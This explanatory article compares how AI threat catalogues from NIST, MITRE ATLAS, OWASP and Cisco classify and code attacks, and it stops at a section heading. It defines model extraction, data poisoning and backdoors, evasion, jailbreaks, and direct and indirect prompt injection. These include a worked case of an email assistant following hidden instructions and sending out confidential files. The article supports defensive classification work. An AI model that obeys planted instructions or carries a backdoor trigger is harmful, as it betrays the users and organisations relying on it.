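# How AI security threat catalogues are designed: categories, identifiers and overlaps

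## AI threat catalogues and the attacks they list

An AI threat catalogue is a published list of ways to attack or misuse AI systems. Each entry has a name, a definition and usually a short code, and most entries belong to a broader category. Standards bodies, volunteer security communities and companies compile these catalogues, using a format borrowed from older catalogues of software flaws and computer intrusions. Four catalogues show most of the design choices: the adversarial machine learning report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ATLAS knowledge base of the American non-profit MITRE, the Top 10 lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and a framework from the network equipment company Cisco.

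Suppose a company sells access to a language model through an API, an interface that other programs use to send requests. Its security team notices that one customer has sent several million questions in a month, spread over every subject the model covers. Some weeks later, a rival offers a model with strikingly similar answers. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, holds a copy of an older ATLAS entry that describes this well-known method. The attacker repeatedly queries the victim's model, collects the answers into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that imitates the first.

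The team has to report this attack, which NIST calls model extraction (NISTAML.031). Nobody broke into the system, so "break-in" would be the wrong name. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), such cases are hard to prove because the attacker uses the system as its makers intended, only on a larger scale and with cleverer queries. A shared name helps the team find earlier cases and tell a regulator or an insurer what happened.

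Counting attacks also depends on having agreed names for them. The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents and hazards, drawn largely from press reports, but it has no category for attacks on AI systems. *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an October 2026 article in the Japanese technology publication @IT, therefore relies on its writer's own sorting of the cases. Of about 9,900 cases recorded between August 2024 and August 2026, the writer judged about 240, or roughly 2%, to be attacks on an AI system. Someone using a different definition of an attack could well get another figure, and there is no agreed definition to settle which is right.

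Naming an attack also lets defenders link countermeasures to it. OWASP lists model extraction, the copying of a model, under "unbounded consumption". Its advice there, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, includes limiting how many requests one source may send in a given period. NIST, however, lists model extraction under privacy compromises. A team that looks up the same finding in both catalogues will therefore find it grouped with runaway computing bills in OWASP's and with leaks of personal data in NIST's.

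### The basic attacks

An attacker can interfere with a machine learning model while it learns from training data or later, when it responds to users' inputs. They can also use the trained model to uncover information that its owner wanted to keep private. The attack names below recur across the catalogues, although their definitions differ slightly.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters the input but not the model, so that the model gets it wrong. For a classifier f and an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where "small" usually means that a person would overlook the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) cites cases in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others in which autonomous vehicles swerved into oncoming lanes.

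In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds, changes or relabels training examples so that the model learns something false. In *model poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, for instance by offering a doctored model for download or by sending corrupted updates to a model that many participants train jointly. Either attack can produce a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase or a sticker in an image, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so the owner may not notice the backdoor.

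In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples from their training data than on new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. Confirming that a record was included can do harm if, for example, everyone in the dataset had the same disease. In *model inversion*, the attacker works back from the model's outputs to features of the training data, and may recover an approximate face from a face recognition system. NIST's index has no entry called model inversion and lists "reconstruction" instead. In *model extraction*, the attacker tries to obtain the model itself rather than information about its training data, either by recovering its parameters or by building a copy that behaves closely enough to replace it. Extraction is easy to confuse with inversion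 because both can work through repeated queries.

*Prompt injection* is possible because a large language model (LLM) receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker types the hostile text into the model's input. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines this as manipulation of the user's prompt to override system directives, bypass safety constraints or redirect the model towards the attacker's objectives. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants the text in a web page, an email or a document, and the model reads it later while working for someone else, who may not know it is there. OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, is wider than Cisco's. It includes input from a legitimate user that changes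 the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, so under it prompt injection does not require an attacker.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some writers treat jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompt injection. Others use "jailbreak" for attacks that defeat the model's own safety rules and "injection" for attacks that defeat the application developer's instructions.

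In a *denial of service* attack, the attacker makes a system unavailable or too expensive to run, either by sending a large number of requests or by sending a few inputs that need an unusual amount of computation. NIST has a separate entry for the second method, named "energy-latency". OWASP's "unbounded consumption" entry covers both outages and excessive costs.

### The catalogues that served as models

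AI threat catalogues had precedents in four older catalogues, all of which MITRE has run for most of their history. Each describes a different aspect of conventional computer security, and a single intrusion shows how they differ. In May 2023 criminals began breaking into MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to exchange large files, by inserting database commands into web requests, a method known as SQL injection.

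CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of individual flaws in particular products. The flaw in MOVEit is CVE-2023-34362, a number that lets the vendor, customers and makers of scanning tools know they are discussing the same flaw. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of mistake in design or code. The mistake here, a failure to keep user input separate from database commands, is CWE-89, which many other CVE records share. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) describes the usual steps attackers take to exploit such a weakness, and it lists SQL injection as CAPEC-66.

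ATT&CK covers the whole intrusion, including what attackers do before and after they exploit a flaw. MITRE (2026) calls it a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, grounded in real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. The MOVEit break-ins fall under the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application", which applies whatever the flaw in the application. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the part on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the release of 13 October 2026.

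CVE suits AI systems least well of the four. A CVE record requires a defect in an identifiable product, which the vendor can normally repair. As @IT explains, an attacker can manipulate an AI system's output while the system runs to specification and reports no error, so there may be nothing to patch. A model is vulnerable to evasion because of how it learned, and a new version will probably have the same weakness. This helps explain why MITRE modelled its AI catalogue on ATT&CK, in which an entry describes an attacker's actions and doesn't require a defective product.

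### Who publishes the four main catalogues

NIST, the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, publishes its catalogue as a report with a two-page attack index near the front. NIST published the first edition on 4 January 2024 and the second, numbered AI 100-2e2025, on 24 March 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the second edition for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. They want to establish a common language that later standards and practice guides can use, and they stress that the guidance is voluntary and the terminology incomplete.

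NIST planned to update the report every year, but the next revision took longer and is still a draft. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November 2026 for comment until 18 December. It focuses on agentic systems, which plan and act through software tools with little supervision, and has a separate index for attacks on them. The draft also has a new number, SP 2400-102, and new vocabulary. The abstract of Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses "SI systems", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition had "AI systems". The March 2025 report remains the final text until NIST completes the revision. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) page lists an error on page x of that report, where the index of codes begins.

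MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is an online knowledge base for people who defend computer systems. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say it is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths that AI opens up. ATLAS dates from October 2020, and MITRE now issues a release every month. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks, contributed to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. ATLAS draws on ATT&CK, and 14 of the 16 tactics in the data file for release 2026.07 link to an ATT&CK tactic (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the latter covering preparations such as training a stand-in model to rehearse on. ATLAS also labels techniques by the strength of the evidence for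 them. A "feasible" technique has been made to work in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), while a "realized" technique is one that attackers have used in real incidents.

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers have long published a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its LLM list does the same for software built on language models, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. The first edition came out in 2023 and the third in August 2026. OWASP (2026) addresses the list to developers, architects, security teams and the executives who oversee them. Each entry explains a risk and gives attack scenarios and countermeasures. A companion Top 10 covers agentic applications. For the 2026 edition, the compilers tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for the first time, according to the announcement by OWASP (2026).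 The security vendors who praise the list in that announcement also sponsor the project.

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, launched on 16 December 2025, is the newest of the four. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI security research, told Axios in *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* that her team had found the existing frameworks insufficient. The team wanted one structure for attacks on AI systems and for harmful content, which most earlier compilers had kept separate, and they wanted both executives and engineers to be able to use it. The initial release has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco is also mapping its commercial product AI Defense to the framework.

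Chang and colleagues base their case for a new catalogue partly on a table that rates the others on seven dimensions, such as content safety and supply chain. Their own framework gets a "yes" on all seven. MITRE ATLAS gets a "no" for multiple agents and tools, which is hard to reconcile with its change log, which shows that MITRE had added techniques for agentic AI, developed with the security company Zenity, three months earlier. The table is better read as a statement of what Cisco set out to cover than as an independent audit. The publishers also have ties to one another. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's 2025 report, worked at Cisco, and Cisco presents that report as a partnership with NIST through Robust Intelligence, a company it had acquired.

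### Lists, trees and matrices

The OWASP catalogue is a list of ten entries, with no broader categories above them. The order of the entries shows a team with little time where to start. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that in 2026 prompt injection came first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs). Improper output handling came tenth.

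OWASP's top ten ranking has a mixed basis. Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's admission that prompt injection would not make the list if recorded incidents alone decided the order. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, and incident numbers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

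Entries in a list may also overlap. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant with access to every folder follows them and sends out confidential files. The incident counts as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. If a company records it under all three labels and then adds up the totals for each label, it counts one incident three times.

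In a *tree*, every entry belongs to one broader category. In Cisco's framework, for example, direct prompt injection is one of four techniques under the objective "goal hijacking", and techniques are divided into more specific sub-techniques. An analyst can count last year's goal hijacking cases by adding up the cases under the four techniques, and the total will be correct as long as each case has one code and each technique has one parent. Chang and colleagues meet the second condition by assigning each technique to a single objective, even though they acknowledge that techniques often serve several. NIST's index is laid out like a tree, but prompt injection appears under four different headings, so its categories can't be added up in the same way.

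ATLAS and ATT&CK are *matrices*. Each column is a tactic, with the techniques that serve it listed underneath. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, although real attackers skip steps and go back. An incident appears as a path across several columns. The rival who copied the language model might have read the company's technical blog (Reconnaissance), opened an account on the API (AI Model Access) and collected the answers (Exfiltration). If the rival then used the copy to work out inputs that fool the original, the path would also include AI Attack Staging. A matrix helps investigators see at which step a defence could have stopped the attack. It is less useful for statistics because each code represents a step, so a thoroughly investigated incident with eight recorded steps weighs more in the totals than a poorly documented one with two.

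## What each catalogue classifies

Catalogues with different layouts also tend to differ in their *unit of classification*, the kind of thing they list. A code in ATLAS identifies a step an attacker took, while an entry in OWASP's list describes a risk a developer should reduce. Most catalogues list attacks, weaknesses, risks or harms, and a single incident can involve all four.

When the email assistant followed hidden instructions and sent out confidential files, the attack was planting the instructions. The weakness was the assistant's access to every folder, which it had before the attack. The harm fell on the people whose details were in the files, and it would have been the same if an employee had sent them by mistake. A risk combines several of these. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be,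 so a full description of a risk includes both an event and a consequence.

The unit a catalogue classifies also limits what it can cover. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks, so they leave out flaws that make a system inaccurate when nobody is attacking it. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises ATLAS for largely excluding unfairness, unintended behaviour and drift. His description is right, but drift (the loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data) has no attacker, so MITRE could not add it without changing what ATLAS lists.

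Disputes over a category are sometimes about the unit being classified. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 documented flaws and included viruses and Trojan horses among their categories. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats the objection that a classifier should look for the underlying defect rather than treat the virus as the flaw. But Landwehr and colleagues had defined a flaw as any part of a program that can make the system violate its security requirements, including parts put there on purpose, so more facts about viruses would not settle the dispute. Some catalogue compilers now state the unit explicitly. In *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026), a table of earlier taxonomies has a column for the unit, with entries such as "defect", "fault" and "attack".

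Once a catalogue's compilers have chosen a unit, they need a *dividing principle*, a single question that splits a category into smaller ones. For attacks, the question might be what the attacker wants, which part of the system the attacker touches, or when the attack takes place. Landwehr and colleagues write that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe from which those specimens are drawn". Their own first division, for example, separates accidental flaws from intentional ones because the remedies differ. If most flaws are accidents, an organisation should spend more on code review and testing. If insiders plant most of them, it may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers.

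### Tests of a good classification

Traditionally, a classification should use one dividing principle at each level, have no overlapping categories, and leave nothing out. A car park with separate areas for cars, lorries and red vehicles fails all three tests because it mixes type with colour, a red lorry belongs in two areas, and a blue motorcycle belongs in none.

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives a longer list of requirements for categories in computer security, based on an earlier one by Amoroso: they should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. "Repeatable" means different people who classify the same case get the same result. "Accepted" means the categories are logical and intuitive enough for others to adopt.

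Howard and Longstaff use these tests to reject plain lists of attack names. One list they examine has 24 terms, including both "virus" and "logic bomb", although a virus may contain a logic bomb. They argue that better definitions would not solve the problem, because real attackers combine several methods and the classifier would still need several terms. They also reject sorting all attacks into just three categories: corruption, leakage and denial. Most attacks fit one of these, but an investigator learns very little from knowing which one.

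"A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents" divides an attack into five parts. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, which achieves an unauthorised result. Each part has a short list of terms, with 8 tools, 3 kinds of vulnerability, 11 actions, 7 targets and 5 results, or 34 terms in all. These terms can be combined into 9,240 descriptions, although many of the combinations could never occur. An attacker who uses several methods gets several descriptions, which are grouped into an incident.

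*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines the same idea formally. A taxonomy consists of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, and every object has exactly one characteristic from each dimension. The ban on overlap therefore applies only within a dimension, so an attack can be "against a generative model" in one dimension and "during training" in another.

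Nickerson and colleagues ask the compiler to choose a "meta-characteristic", a general property from which all the others should follow, so that the dimensions don't become a random collection. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy. A classification of computers for buyers who care about processing power would look at processors and memory, while one for buyers who care about ease of use would look at the interface. This is the closest any of these sources comes to the rule of one principle per level. Compilers often work less deliberately. Nickerson and colleagues found no stated method in 30 of the 73 published taxonomies they surveyed.

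The papers differ on how strictly to apply the tests. Landwehr and colleagues made their categories exclusive and exhaustive where they could, but say that this is often infeasible at the finer levels. When they classify their 50 flaws by how each got into the system, two appear in two places. Howard and Longstaff expect even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of the six tests, particularly when the information is imprecise, as it usually is in incident reports. Nickerson and colleagues make exclusive and exhaustive characteristics part of the definition of a taxonomy. But they aim only for a useful taxonomy and say that nobody can define the best one, partly because the qualities they want conflict. For example, a scheme should be concise enough to learn but detailed enough to tell the objects apart.

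These tests are still in use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) checks a new classification of people who might misuse AI models against eight objective and five subjective conditions from Nickerson and colleagues. *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) adds a requirement for a clear process for including new items, which matters in a young field. Practitioners disagree about whether categories should overlap. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, written for police forces and computer security incident response teams, lists mutually exclusive categories as one of those teams' good practices. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which serves a similar community, states that its categories are not exclusive and that one incident may need several.

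### The levels of the four main catalogues

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five attributes: the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. For the rival who copied a language model through its API, the system was generative and the stage was deployment, since the model had finished training. The rival's goal, which NIST expresses as the property of the system under attack, was to break confidentiality. The rival could send queries and presumably knew little about the model's internals.

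NIST's index gives only two of these attributes their own level. The first level separates predictive from generative AI. The second mostly groups attacks by the property they violate (availability, integrity or privacy), with another heading for misuse of generative systems. The second level also includes "Supply chain attacks", although this heading describes an attack's route, which an attacker can use to damage any of the properties.

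The other attributes appear in the names of individual entries, with no fixed pattern. "Black-box evasion" refers to the attacker's knowledge, because a black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. "Clean-label poisoning" refers to capability, because the attacker can add training examples but cannot change their labels. "Misaligned outputs" refers to a result. "Evasion" and "black-box evasion" are listed at the same level, although the second is a form of the first. In the chapter on predictive AI, black-box evasion is instead a subsection of evasion.

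The chapter on generative AI departs further from the index. It groups attacks first by route, into supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, and then divides indirect prompt injection into availability, integrity and privacy. An analyst who records only a code from the index loses most of the five attributes. The split by system type can also hide an entry. Model extraction appears in the index only under predictive AI, so a team whose language model has been copied will not find it under generative AI.

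ATLAS classifies goals and methods at separate levels. Its tactics are goals, and 14 of the 16 tactic definitions in MITRE's data file begin with "The adversary is trying to", followed by an aim such as stealing account names or avoiding detection. The definition of AI Model Access is similar but worded slightly differently. The exception is AI Attack Staging, a phase of work in which, by MITRE's definition, the attacker uses knowledge of the target to tailor the attack.

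Below the tactics, the dividing principle varies by technique. MITRE divides "Search Open Technical Databases" by where the attacker looks: journals, collections of unreviewed papers, or company blogs. It divides "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" by what the attacker obtains, such as datasets or models. Each division still uses a single principle, so it passes the traditional test. Unlike NIST, MITRE treats the type of system as a label rather than a branch of a tree, so it doesn't have to repeat a technique for each type. "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" appears once in the file, with labels for predictive, generative and agentic AI.

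OWASP's list has one level, and its entries describe different parts of an attack. In Howard and Longstaff's terms, prompt injection is close to an action, excessive agency and improper output handling are vulnerabilities, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. The email assistant incident therefore fits three entries, which cover how the attacker got in, why the assistant could do so much damage, and what the company lost.

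OWASP's list does badly on the traditional tests, and a list of ten is bound to leave things out. But these tests matter less for a list meant to help developers decide what to fix. A developer can follow the advice under all three headings without contradiction. A risk also involves both a cause and a consequence, so its name can reasonably come from either. Chang and colleagues object that the list gives too little detail on how attacks appear in practice. A second level would help with that but would make the list longer.

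Cisco's framework has four levels. An objective is why the attacker acts, a technique is how, a sub-technique is a more specific variant, and a procedure is the exact implementation. For example, an attacker whose objective is goal hijacking might use direct prompt injection as the technique and prompt obfuscation as the sub-technique. The procedure would be the particular encoding used to disguise the text. Chang and colleagues don't count procedures, because there are already many and they change too quickly for a complete catalogue to be worthwhile.

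Cisco's framework does not use sub-techniques consistently. They are supposed to be variants of a method, and most are, but the 25 under the technique "Harmful Content" are subjects such as hate speech, malware and unauthorised legal advice. More than a fifth of the 112 sub-techniques therefore describe what the model produced but not how anyone got it to do so.

### Are Cisco's objectives goals?

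Chang and colleagues define objectives as the "ultimate goals or motives" behind an attack. They expect an organisation to decide which goals threaten it most and to test its defences accordingly. The 19 names are roughly sorted below by whether they fit this definition, that is, whether each describes something an attacker could want. Some are borderline.

| What the name describes | Cisco's objectives |
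|---|---|
| Something an attacker could want | Communication Compromise; Persistence; Sabotage / Integrity Degradation; Data Privacy Violations; Model Theft / Extraction; Adversarial Evasion; Availability Abuse; Privilege Compromise; Surveillance; System Misuse / Malicious Application |
| A method | Goal Hijacking; Jailbreak; Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation; Feedback Loop Manipulation |
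| A route or a part of the system | Supply Chain Compromise; Action-Space and Integration Abuse; Cyber-Physical / Sensor Attacks |
| A kind of input | Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks |
| A kind of output | Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content |

About half of Cisco's 19 objectives fit its definition without the word "ultimate", and perhaps six fit the full definition. Attackers seek persistence (continued access to a system), higher privileges and ways to avoid detection in order to do something else. ATLAS can consistently list all three as tactics because it defines a tactic as the goal of one step. Cisco could adopt that looser definition and keep these objectives, along with Communication Compromise.

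Jailbreak is the clearest case where the separation between an attacker's objective and technique fails. In Chang and colleagues' own example, an attacker uses a jailbreak to make a system generate hate speech, malware or disinformation, so the content is the goal and the jailbreak is the means. The objective "Jailbreak" also contains only one technique, with the same name, so recording both adds nothing. The same is true of "Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation".

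In Cisco's report, OB-002 is the code for Jailbreak and OB-005 is the code for Persistence, but the body text calls them "data theft" and "system manipulation". The names in the body text may be left over from an earlier draft.

Supply Chain Compromise fails as an objective for another reason. It identifies where the attack came in, not what the attacker wanted. Someone who slips a doctored package into a public software library does it for a later result, such as stealing passwords or opening a way into a company's network. The objective also includes a sub-technique called unauthorised system access, while Privilege Compromise has a technique called unauthorised access, so an analyst has to choose whether to record how the attacker got in or what the attacker gained.

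The Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks objective groups attacks by the inputs they use, such as combinations of text, images and sound. Elsewhere in the framework, input type is a lower-level distinction. Goal Hijacking, for example, has a technique for multi-modal injection, with sub-techniques for images, audio and video. A separate objective covers false signals to sensors. An analyst counting last year's attacks that involved sound would have to search all three objectives.

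These faults matter for Cisco's intended use. A bank listing the attacker goals it fears most might name fraud or the theft of customer data, but it probably wouldn't name "multi-modal risks", even if it had good reasons to test its voice assistant.

### The case for mixed principles

Mixed categories are defensible because people look things up by what they already know. A responder who finds a malicious package knows the attack route on the first day but may never learn the motive. A tester examining a voice assistant starts from sound, and a content moderator starts from an offensive output. If they could search a catalogue only by the attacker's goal, each of them would have to guess it, and the guess would be recorded as fact.

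Nickerson and colleagues lend some support to this view. They say that what makes a taxonomy useful depends on its expected use, and that for finding one's way around a subject, the standard might be how easily a user finds related objects grouped together. Supply Chain Compromise meets that standard even though it fails as a goal. NIST also lists supply chain attacks under their own heading among the violated properties, and OWASP has had an entry for supply chain vulnerabilities. Compilers with quite different schemes have made the same exception, presumably because the people who check packages and suppliers need one place to look.

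Huwyler deliberately defines his nine threat domains by a mix of three criteria: the stage of the AI life cycle, the department responsible, and the type of loss. He reports that all 133 cases he examined from a public database of AI incidents fitted one of the nine. This is evidence that the scheme leaves little out, but not that the domains are distinct. Model extraction suggests that they overlap, since it appears in the Adversarial domain as "Oracle/Extraction Attacks", because of how the attack works, and in the IP Threat domain as "Model Extraction/Theft", because of what the owner loses. Of the 133 cases, 81 (61%) fell into the single domain of Misuse, which includes prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI tools. These threats share little that would help anyone prevent them.

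Users need several ways to find entries in a catalogue, as the defence of mixed principles shows, but a compiler can provide them without mixing principles at one level. Landwehr and colleagues classified each of their 50 flaws three times, by how it entered the system, when it entered and where in the system it was. A reader could start from any of the three. The flaws could still be counted, because the main assignments under each question add up to 50. Landwehr and colleagues could report, for instance, that 22 flaws dated from the requirements, specification or design stage without deciding whether that mattered more than where the flaws were.

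Answering separate questions for every case takes more work, and an incident report may not contain the answers. Trusted Introducer recommends that organisations exchanging reports use only its main categories, and asks whether finer ones are worth the extra effort even for internal use. A small response team might reasonably decide that one slightly muddled label, applied every time, is better than five clear ones that nobody fills in. That choice is harder to justify for a company that wants to publish statistics.

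### Classifying by origin, cause and consequence

Catalogues of AI risks, which include failures without an attacker, divide their entries in other ways. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them and reports that IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by where they originate, under five headings: training data, inference (the stage at which a trained model processes inputs), output, non-technical and agentic. Grouping risks by origin makes it easier to assign responsibility, since the people who prepare the training data, for example, can take the risks under that heading. The last two headings fit this principle less well, because "non-technical" covers whatever is left after the technical origins and "agentic" describes a type of system. If an agent gives away private information in its answer, the risk could belong under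 either "output" or "agentic".

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of 1,725 risks that its compilers extracted from 74 existing frameworks. Those frameworks had their own units and principles, so the compilers replaced the original categories with two classifications. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by their source, and the Domain Taxonomy sorts them by their consequences and impacts. In the terms of Nickerson and colleagues, cause and consequence are separate dimensions, so a risk can have a place in both without any overlap. For example, an attack and a developer's carelessness can both lead to a leak of personal data. The two classifications let a privacy officer group these risks together when planning how to notify the people affected, and let an engineer separate them when trying to prevent the next leak.

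## How the identifiers are built and why they are nested

A risk that appears in two classifications needs one label that works in both. Names are unreliable labels because publishers reword them and writers misremember them. Chang's (2026) Cisco slide deck, *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, calls one OWASP entry "Insecure Output Handling" in one row and "Improper Output Handling" in another. Both rows give the code LLM05:2025, so a reader can tell they refer to the same entry.

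The company whose language model a rival copied could report the attack under the NIST, ATLAS or Cisco codes in this table. The OWASP and CWE codes are for other entries and show different ways of building a code.

| Code | Entry | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.031 | Model Extraction | NISTAML (NIST, adversarial machine learning); 03 (Privacy Compromises); 1 (entry) |
| AML.T0024.002 | Extract AI Model | AML (adversarial machine learning); T (technique); 0024 (technique number); 002 (sub-technique number) |
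| AITech-10.1 | Model Extraction | AITech (technique); 10 (objective OB-010, Model Theft / Extraction); 1 (technique) |
| AISubtech-10.1.1 | API Query Stealing | AISubtech (sub-technique); 10.1 (the technique above it); 1 (variant) |
| LLM01:2025 | Prompt Injection | LLM (the list); 01 (rank); 2025 (edition) |
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijacking | ASI (the agentic list); 01 (position) |
| CWE-1427 | Improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | CWE (the catalogue); 1427 (serial number) |

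### What the parts stand for

The letters at the front usually identify the catalogue, and without them different publishers could use the same code for different entries. MITRE especially needs a prefix because its ATLAS codes otherwise have the same format as its ATT&CK codes. For example, "Exploit Public-Facing Application" is T1190 in ATT&CK and AML.T0049 in ATLAS.

Prefixes can still confuse people. The agentic list comes from the Agentic Security Initiative, according to OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026). ASI presumably stands for that name, but many people who work on AI will read it as "artificial superintelligence". Chang's slides also cite OWASP threats to agents under different codes, such as AAI001:2025 for "Agent Authorization and Control Hijacking". These codes run to at least AAI014, so they can't be the Top 10, and AAI001 is a different entry from ASI01.

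In the index by Vassilev and colleagues, category codes have two digits after the dot and entry codes have three. NISTAML.031 means entry 1 in category 03, although it looks like number 31. The codes don't follow the report's section numbers. Model extraction is entry 1 in its category, but its section number is 2.4.4 because it is the fourth attack in the section on privacy.

MITRE counts from zero, so AML.T0024.002 is the third sub-technique of its technique. The T distinguishes techniques from tactics, which have TA.

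Cisco's identifiers show an entry's level twice, in the prefix and in how many numbers follow it, which makes mistakes easier to spot. For example, the appendix by Chang and colleagues lists "AITech-10.2.1: Model Inversion", which has the prefix of a technique but the three numbers of a sub-technique. If this line is counted as a technique, the appendix has 40 techniques, as the report states, but only 111 of the 112 sub-techniques. Cisco has probably merged two entries, AITech-10.2 and AISubtech-10.2.1.

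Among these examples, only OWASP's codes include the edition. If NIST changes its definition of model extraction, the code NISTAML.031 will stay the same, so a careful citation also has to include the report's edition. MITRE also puts its version number, such as 2026.07, in the data file rather than in the codes.

The CWE code contains the least information. CWE-1427 covers software that builds a prompt from outside input without neutralising any instructions hidden there. CWE-89, the weakness behind the MOVEit break-ins, is much the same mistake with database commands. A reader can't tell from the numbers that the two are related and has to look up the records to find out.

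### Nested and opaque codes

A nested identifier contains the code of the category above it, as NISTAML.031 contains NISTAML.03. The number in an opaque identifier, such as CWE-1427, is unrelated to the entry's place in the hierarchy.

A library book often has two identifiers, a shelf mark that gives its subject and a barcode with an arbitrary number. In the Dewey Decimal system, for example, the shelf mark 516 means geometry, which falls within 510, mathematics. If the librarians decide that the book is really about art, they print a new shelf mark but keep the same barcode.

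Nested codes are easy to use without special software. If an analyst sorts a spreadsheet of NIST codes as plain text, those beginning with NISTAML.03 appear together, directly below the category's own code. An investigator who knows only that private information leaked can record NISTAML.03 and add the third digit later. A reader who sees an unfamiliar code can tell which category NIST chose for it, although some entries also appear under categories that their codes don't show.

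Identifiers sort correctly as text only if their numbers have a fixed width. MITRE and NIST use leading zeros, but Cisco uses them only for objectives, not for techniques. This causes two small problems, mostly for people working in spreadsheets. Sorted as text, AISubtech-15.1.10 comes before AISubtech-15.1.2, and AITech-10.1 comes before AITech-2.1. Matching AITech-10.1 to the objective OB-010 also requires converting "10" to "010" first.

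The main disadvantage of a nested code is that it goes out of date when its entry moves to another category. Suppose NIST decided that model extraction was theft and had little to do with privacy, and moved it to a new category, 06. Its code would change from NISTAML.031 to NISTAML.061. Every contract, test report and database that cited the old code would need correcting, or readers would at least need a table linking the two codes. NIST could keep the old code, but its first two digits would then point to the wrong category.

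Cisco's report uses one code for two different attacks, apparently by accident. In the main text, AITech-1.3 is the technique of multi-agent prompt injection. In the appendix, AITech-1.3 is "Goal Manipulation", and multi-agent prompt injection is a variant of direct prompt injection with the code AISubtech-1.1.3. If a tester takes the code from the main text and a colleague looks it up in the appendix, the colleague will find a different attack.

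Such mistakes are hard to notice when most neighbouring numbers are in use, because a wrong digit usually produces another valid code. In Chang's slides, a table for one scanning tool labels 9.1.3 "Code Obfuscation", while a table for another labels it "Unauthorized or Unsolicited Network Access". A reader can spot the conflict only because Chang prints the names too. Opaque codes have the same weakness when they are numbered in sequence, so it is safer to write the code and the name together under either design.

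An opaque code doesn't have to change when an entry moves, but readers have to look it up to know what it means. Publishers also have to store every relationship separately. For example, Reconnaissance is AML.TA0002 in ATLAS and TA0043 in ATT&CK, so MITRE's data file for ATLAS has a separate field for the matching ATT&CK code. The best argument for nesting is that someone reading a printed audit report can't follow such links instantly, as a program can.

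### The compromise in ATLAS

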